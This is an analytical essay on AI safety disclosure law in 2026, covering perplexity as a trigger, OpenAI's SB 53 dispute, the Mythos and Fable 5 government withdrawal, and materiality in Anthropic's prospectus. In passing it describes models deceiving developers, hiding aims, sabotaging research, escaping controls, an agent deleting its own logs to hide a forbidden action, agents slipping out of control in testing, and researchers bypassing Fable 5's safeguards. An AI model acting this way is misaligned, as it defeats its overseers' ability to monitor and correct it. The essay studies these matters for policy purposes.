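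Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Suppose the passage has two words, and the model gave the correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16. The square root, because there are two words, is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. For a passage of *N* pieces, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct piece:

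perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*)

The part inside the brackets of exp is called the loss. Lower loss means lower perplexity and better prediction.

OpenAI had already published its own figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which tracks how well the company's base models, those that have completed only the first stage of training, predict its own code. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

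If the faster pace continued, fixed limits that would have been reached a year apart at the old rate would be reached about every seven weeks. Regulators would have little time to review the safeguards for one limit before the next was reached.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can easily game it, and that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

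The last objection is especially serious for disclosure. Reinforcement learning comes after the stage that OpenAI's record covers, and it can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without improving the base model's predictions. A company close to a limit could leave its base model unchanged and put its effort into this later training, which would increase the danger without changing the base model's perplexity. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August, so it evidently saw risk at that stage.

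Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It is a single number, developers can measure it before a model is finished, and luck has little effect on the score if the passage is long enough. A base model only predicts text and does not refuse questions, so safeguards would not distort the score as they did on the biology test. A company would also have less scope to dispute whether it had crossed the threshold.

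To use this measure across companies, however, someone would have to choose the text. OpenAI's code cannot serve as a shared test, because rivals cannot see it and should not be able to train on it. A neutral body could test every company's models on a secret collection of text, scoring them per character because models divide text into pieces differently. It would need to replace the collection regularly in case some of it leaked.

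Even then, an agency that learned a model's perplexity had fallen from 4 to 3.5 would not know whether the model could attack a hospital or had only become better at predicting routine code. Perplexity could reasonably serve as an early warning that requires a developer to notify a regulator in confidence and run a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests. It should not replace the tests as a trigger, because a finding like Astra's would need reporting even if the model's perplexity had not changed.

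## GPT-5.3-Codex and the duty to describe a safety framework truthfully

On 5 February 2026, six months before the Astra finding, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a lower capability threshold than the one in the Astra finding. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). The group relied on the parts of California's SB 53 that require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and not to mislead anyone about them. The law's rules on incident reports were not at issue because the group did not allege an accident.

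### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had safeguards against customers misusing the model. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and made frequent users of its riskier hacking abilities verify their identity. The complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had read the framework as "probably" requiring these safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model with High hacking ability.

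According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had been monitoring internal use of such models for five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document its safety committee uses to judge whether safeguards are good enough. Because OpenAI came close to conceding the facts, the dispute is mostly about whether the framework required anything better.

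### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said the framework did not require these safeguards for this model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests. The spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

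OpenAI's reading has a sensible basis. To sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, a model would need to get through security and also carry out a long plan without help. If it cannot carry out such a plan, strict safeguards against the combination may add little. OpenAI had also rated the model High only as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it was. On the day of release, it disclosed both its reading of the framework and the weakness of its monitoring, which a company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to do.

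The evidence on autonomy is the weak part of the reply. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It rated the model High in hacking because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

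Some test results also make OpenAI's conclusion less certain. In OpenAI's own tests, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on hacking tasks over tens of hours. These results do not show that the model could have run a secret sabotage campaign.

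The Midas Project also said that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side. The "probably" in the 2025 critique is useful evidence because it predates the dispute. It suggests that the Midas Project's reading is more natural, but that there was some real doubt.

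### Four duties that need no incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes four duties that apply even if nothing has gone wrong. It defines "large" developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Everyone |
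| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | By the time outsiders can use a new or substantially modified model | Everyone |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | All frontier developers on catastrophic risk and how they manage it; large ones also on whether they follow their framework | At all times | Anyone the statement reaches |

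The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. SB 53 does not specify how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be.

A transparency report gives basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card can serve as the report. A model that stays inside the company doesn't need one.

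The internal-use summaries partly fill this gap, but the public does not see them. Lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Charnock and colleagues found little guidance on what developers should disclose about internal models, and suggest covering their capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. If OpenAI had followed this advice in a summary on GPT-5.3-Codex, the state would have learned that the company's monitoring could not stop the model while it was acting.

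The ban on false statements also covers statements made outside these documents, such as in a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely says that a model is harmless but has not looked at the test results, the statement would probably fail the second condition.

### How a voluntary threshold becomes enforceable

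OpenAI chose its own High threshold and decided what would follow when a model reached it. But under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined even if it has said nothing false. Only the Attorney General can bring a case to impose the fine.

The good-faith exception covers statements but not the duty to comply. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken its framework even if it had honestly misunderstood its own wording. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so it might be smaller for an honest mistake.

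A claim that OpenAI made a false statement would be harder to win. The system card's introduction says that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead someone who read no further. But a later section explains which safeguards OpenAI thought the framework required and describes the limits of its monitoring. OpenAI could also argue that its reading was honest and reasonable.

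OpenAI now relies on its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, so a court would first have to decide which document was binding. If the Preparedness Framework was not OpenAI's official framework in February, the claim that OpenAI failed to comply would depend on the wording of the document that was. OpenAI does not seem to have made this argument in public.

OpenAI could also have changed the framework. SB 53 allows a developer to publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, so OpenAI could probably have added the autonomy condition the day before the release. If the note in the system card was a material change, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a revised framework with its reasons, but it had nothing to publish if the note only explained what the framework already meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing"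 because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta was then expanding the office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

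His November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach makes a similar accusation about later events. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under an unfair competition law that lets it rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant.

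### Which inaccuracies are material

SB 53 does not define "materially", so whether a false statement is material depends on what its readers have to decide. Those readers include customers choosing a model, officials deciding whether to investigate, and members of the public who want to know whether a developer has its models under control.

Suppose a developer's framework promises a test of 500 biology questions before each release. Staff drop 20 questions that contain errors, and the model answers 197 of the remaining 480 correctly, or 41 percent. The developer then wrongly states in its transparency report that the model was tested on all 500. Even if the model had answered the missing 20 correctly, its score would have been 43 percent, far below the developer's threshold of 80 percent, so the false statement would not change anyone's view of the model.

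Suppose another developer promises that any model able to break into well-protected networks will run inside the company only under a monitor that can stop it immediately. In practice, an engineer reads the model's logs the next morning. The company still says in its transparency report that it applied every safeguard in its framework. This false statement is material even if no attack happened, because an official who believed it would think the company could interrupt an attack, when the model could have been attacking other companies all night.

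A true statement can mislead in the same way. If the report had said only that the company "monitors all internal use", the statement would be accurate, but many readers would still assume that someone could intervene in time.

The word "materially" limits only the ban on false statements. The developer that dropped 20 questions has still failed to follow its framework exactly, and SB 53 makes no exception for small departures. The developer has to rely on the Attorney General choosing not to sue, or on a court setting a very small fine.

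### Whether the rule rewards vague frameworks

A developer can avoid much of this legal risk by promising less. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could challenge the release because xAI had published a number. A promise to deploy only "suitably honest" models would have been much harder to challenge.

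Google's framework is less precise. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then said it had run additional ones. Some of the gain may have come from letting the model reason for longer, so the scores alone do not prove that Google broke its promise. But the wording lets Google decide which increases are material.

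Anthropic's case is the best evidence for the objection. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. Gallagher says this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed promises remain in Anthropic's voluntary policy. The state can therefore fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework but not for breaking the voluntary policy. Anthropic still may not misdescribe the voluntary policy, because the ban on false statements covers anything material a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

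Penalties for false statements could also lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated this possibility, and one thought the penalties would do more good than harm as long as the law also required companies to make sufficiently detailed statements.

Defenders of the rule can reply that vagueness has costs of its own:

- **Markets.** The law firm ZwillGen expects laws like SB 53 to influence contracts, investors' checks and customers' expectations (ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025)). A bank choosing between two models might well prefer the developer that can say exactly how it monitors them.
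- **Staff.** SB 53 protects safety employees who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the framework promised nothing about it. Lawmakers took contractors out of this protection.
- **Regulators.** The Attorney General can fine a developer whose framework leaves out a required topic. A developer that weakens a specific promise must also publish its reasons, which gives critics something to attack.

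These pressures make vagueness less attractive, but Anthropic still published the thinner document. The duty to explain changes is probably the most useful of these pressures because it makes a framework harder to weaken quietly, though it doesn't help if the framework was vague from the start.

Precise promises can also do harm. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its binding commitments created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A strict threshold does little good if it makes the company less willing to admit that a model has crossed it. The policy analyst Dean Ball also argues for flexibility, but on the grounds that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

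There is limited evidence from 2026 on how specific the documents are. Gallagher looks at four companies and selects cases in which they appear to have failed, so her findings may not be typical. She also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that their effectiveness was still uncertain.

Transparency reports can be much more detailed than the law requires. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card lists the result of each simulated attack and reports that outside testers found six ways to completely bypass one of the model's safeguards in 1,375 hours of testing. SB 53 requires only summaries, and lawmakers had dropped requirements to disclose testing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

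Such documents can be very short, as companies' responses to another California law show. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI posted a short document with high-level descriptions and Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services.

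## Claude Mythos and notice to the US government before release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, mainly because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive work and discussed the model's abilities with US officials. By the end of June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for government access to such models before release, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer Anthropic models.

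### What Anthropic found and whom it told

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. The company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before opening an early version to staff on 24 February, the first time it had held such a review before internal release. It announced the model six weeks later.

Scores on standard tests don't fully explain Anthropic's concern. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran in all ten attempts at each, so the test could no longer measure the model's full ability.

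Work on real software was more revealing. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could use four different flaws, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Outside testers also found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though the network had weak security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

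Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, did not require it to hold the model back. Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It dealt with hacking separately. A law that required companies to report only when a model crossed one of their own thresholds would probably have missed the hacking finding, which mattered most.

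The organisations that could fix the flaws heard about them before the public did. By 7 April, many partners had already used the model for several weeks. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It gave the public a partly redacted risk report, the system card, and technical details of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

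For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. Once the company publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April. A developer can therefore prove later what it knew without helping attackers in the meantime.

It is harder to establish when US officials learned of the model. Anthropic's announcement mentions "ongoing discussions with US government officials" but gives no names or dates. The system card lists unnamed government organisations among the outside testers. Officials may have known before the partners did, or only weeks afterwards.

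The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology could receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. But Mythos Preview had no public release, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had to provide it under that wording.

### The June executive order

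President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June and gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework with developers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies the framework to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their hacking ability. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring that ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for coverage after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director.

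The definition does not depend on computing power, unlike the ones in California and the EU. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help design a biological virus or had learned to hide its reasoning from its developer.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection. It does not list any test results, safety reports or incident records the developer must hand over, so officials may have to discover the model's abilities themselves.

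The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, and partners had first received the model on 17 March, the government could have had access from 15 February, nine days before Anthropic opened it to its own staff. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

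The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took this as a sign that the administration was still reluctant to regulate the industry. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order could become a workable system but should have been compulsory. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have made it compulsory without statutory authority.

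A developer that joins a voluntary scheme can still end up with little control. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond, and that a developer can hardly challenge a designation when the standard is undefined and the record is classified.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic look for ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

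At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

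The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

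Even if Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the government could still have had a reason to worry. Researchers had found a way past the safeguards within three days of launch, and Anthropic itself did not think the underlying model was safe for general use without them. Outsiders cannot weigh these arguments properly because most of what they know about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which lost its product.

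On 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, as part of the settlement, Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report any "malicious activity" it found, according to 9to5Mac. The quoted terms do not define malicious activity or set a deadline. Anthropic has also publicly committed to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to notify it quickly of "significant"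 jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

Anthropic and its partners are also drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would score four things:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. If Anthropic used this scale to decide which jailbreaks were significant, it might not have to tell the government about another finding like the one that led to the recall. The company and the government evidently disagreed about whether that finding was material, and a promise to report "significant" jailbreaks does not establish who decides which ones are significant.

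### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's abilities before launch. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

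The attack on Hugging Face began the next day, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July, but it is unclear whether officials knew this when they cleared the model. The clearance concerned who outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.6, while the attack came from OpenAI's own tests. Even a very good review of a release can miss how the developer is using the same model internally.

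### Ability as the trigger

The order's framework differs from an incident law in nearly every element of the duty:

| Element | Incident report in California | Access under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Something a model did, or something that happened to it | What a model is able to do |
| Threshold | Set out in the statute, mostly in terms of harm | Classified |
| Recipient | The state's emergency office | The federal government |
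| Timing | Within 15 days of discovery | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Judge | The developer first | The director of the NSA |
| Force | Compulsory | Voluntary |

Early notice mainly gives software makers time to repair the flaws a new model finds before attackers get an equally good model. An incident report might arrive only after an attacker had used a flaw. The order also creates a clearinghouse to check such flaws and coordinate repairs.

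It also helps that the developer lacks the final say it has over its own capability thresholds. The NSA can apply one standard to every company, and its director has no product to sell. But the agency depends on developers to bring it their models, so a company can, at least in principle, avoid the standard by not submitting its models.

The framework centres on release, so it is poorly suited to models that stay inside a company. The research prototype in the Hugging Face breach, for instance, had no release date to count back 30 days from. OpenAI could have asked whether the model was covered, but the order did not require it to. The framework is also poorly suited to findings that come after release, such as Amazon's. A government that wants to hear about those findings still needs incident reports or a duty to update earlier information.

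### Secret criteria and political discretion

The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August, but it has not published it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, then sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce the request (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

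In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. He listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit what a developer that notifies the US government first may then tell British or EU officials. British officials test models before release, and the European Commission had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos just before Trump signed the order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

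Conner set out the licensing argument more fully for the Center for American Progress, where he works on technology policy. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that after the government pulled Anthropic's models, other developers had good reason to treat its requests as orders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

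"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and early July, when one company could not sell its models until the government relented and another waited for clearance. The finished framework may not work the same way. OpenAI later described the review of Astra as voluntary, and a company might accept a short delay to please an important customer or to share the blame if something goes wrong. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that declined a review would face any consequences.

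Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret. If the questions were known, developers could train a model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. This doesn't justify withholding the procedure, because officials could publish how long a review takes, who may take part and how to contest a decision without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he warns that officials could use the same power to hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or to give one political party early access before an election. Saif Khan, who advised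 the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He also thought the government had failed to hire the experts it needed to make such decisions.

This could make developers less candid. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks and still lost the model for almost three weeks. Another developer might conclude that cooperation offers little protection and that it is better off not discovering alarming test results until after launch. Refusing to cooperate could be even riskier, so most developers will probably take part, but they could volunteer as little as possible. Published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal would give them more reason to be open. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute,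 and bills now before Congress would create such a power.

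## Anthropic's prospectus and the securities test of materiality

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, US securities laws from the 1930s required it to tell buyers honestly what could go wrong with its models. A company offering shares to the public must file a prospectus with the SEC, and buyers can sue if it misleads them about something material.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, a Form S-1. It made the prospectus public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised more than $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

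Anyone can read the prospectus, whereas California and the EU receive incident reports in confidence. But Anthropic had to choose its contents for investors. A fact belonged in it if it would matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares, so facts that mattered a great deal to everyone else did not necessarily have to be included.

### What a reasonable investor would consider important

The US Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries already owned about a third of TSC and wanted to take it over. A TSC shareholder complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about National's influence over TSC. A lower court had asked whether a shareholder *might* consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial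 information.

The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. The fact doesn't have to change the shareholder's decision, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, which includes what investors can learn elsewhere. Repeating a model's published hacking scores in a prospectus therefore adds little, while an unpublished finding that the model can disable its own monitoring could add a lot.

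Much of what investors want to know about AI concerns events that may never happen. The Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was talking to a buyer. Shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price the buyer later paid. The Court said the materiality of such talks depends on how probable the merger is and how large its effect on the company would be.

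Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from one model, and its staff find a flaw with a 10 percent chance of leading regulators to withdraw the model for a year. The expected revenue loss is $2 billion. A $50 million repair bill that the company is sure to pay is much less important. The Court did not set a figure above which an expected loss becomes material, so companies and judges still have to weigh each case.

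### When a test result is ambiguous

Developers often have findings that suggest a danger without proving it. The closest precedent is *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), which concerned Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70 percent of Matrixx's sales. Medical professionals had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx did not disclose these reports while predicting strong growth, and later called claims of a link completely unfounded.

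When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. But the Court also said that adverse reports are not material merely because they exist, since some people who take any popular medicine will fall ill for other reasons. Materiality depends on the source, content and context of the reports.

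The same approach works for an AI evaluation. Suppose a developer earns most of its revenue from a coding agent and tells customers they can check everything the agent does. In 400 test runs, the new version deletes entries from its own activity log three times. The previous version never did so in 400 runs. If both versions were equally likely to delete entries, a split this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so a statistician would not conclude that the new version is worse.

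An investor might still care about three incidents of missing log entries, depending on the cause. If an experienced outside tester found that the agent had deleted the entries to hide a forbidden action, using the same method each time, the finding would probably be material because it would cast doubt on the main promise behind the company's main product. If the logging software had instead crashed three times and lost the entries, the finding would probably be immaterial, because the same number of incidents would not suggest that the model is deceptive.

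A real finding at Anthropic is harder to classify. The company discovered that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staff who reviewed some of the chats found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

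An investor could reasonably ignore this, because the risk remained low and nothing suggests that customers left. A safety regulator would have more reason to care, because the company had missed a gap in its safeguards when it wrote its February risk report and now expected to find others. Under the securities test, however, the regulator's interest counts only if it could lead to something that affects the shares, such as a fine or a ban.

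### What Anthropic told investors

About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in this part, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. At 250 words a minute, it would take more than four and a half hours to read.

The passage that drew the most attention concerns human extinction. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence.

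Other passages describe Anthropic's own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes several of them. On most subjects the company combined something that was already true with something that might follow:

| Subject | What Anthropic reported as fact | What it described as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Advanced AI could threaten humanity if safeguards are inadequate |
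| Concealed behaviour | Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims or actions | AI systems could act harmfully and at scale without human involvement |
| Measuring alignment, or how well a model's aims match its developer's | Models are becoming harder to monitor | The company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" |
| Internal use | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research | Misaligned models could undermine this work, plant flaws in future models or escape the company's controls |
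| Insurance | None | The entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident |

The statement about internal use is unusually helpful because the summaries of such risks that California receives are confidential. Anthropic explained publicly why the danger could compound. If a misaligned model helps write its successor's code and safety tests, staff could miss a flaw that the older model introduced.

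The insurance warning may be the most useful to investors. A manufacturer can often pass the cost of an accident to an insurer. But if no insurer can cover a catastrophe, Anthropic would have to pay from its own assets, and shareholders could lose their whole investment.

### Why "could" can mislead

Suppose 40 of a restaurant's customers got food poisoning last month, and the restaurant warns investors only that customers could get food poisoning. The warning is true, but many readers would assume that no one had fallen ill yet.

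The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied this reasoning to Alphabet, Google's parent company, in *In re Alphabet* (2021). In March 2018, Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of profiles. Staff warned executives that disclosing the fault could draw regulators' attention. Alphabet had warned in its earlier annual report that such problems could damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the fault that October.

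Alphabet argued that the fault was immaterial because Google had already repaired it when Alphabet filed those reports. The court was not persuaded, because Google's business depends on users trusting it with their data. It let the investors' case continue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. Facebook argued that the warning concerned harm to the company, which had not yet occurred. The court held that investors could still have a valid claim because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

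These rulings allowed the cases to continue but did not find that either company had misled anyone. Some other federal courts are more reluctant to treat a warning about the future as a statement about the past. But Anthropic and Meta are both headquartered in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts. The SEC's view is similar to the Ninth Circuit's, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the agency's charges over the wording of its warnings.

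### The incidents Anthropic included

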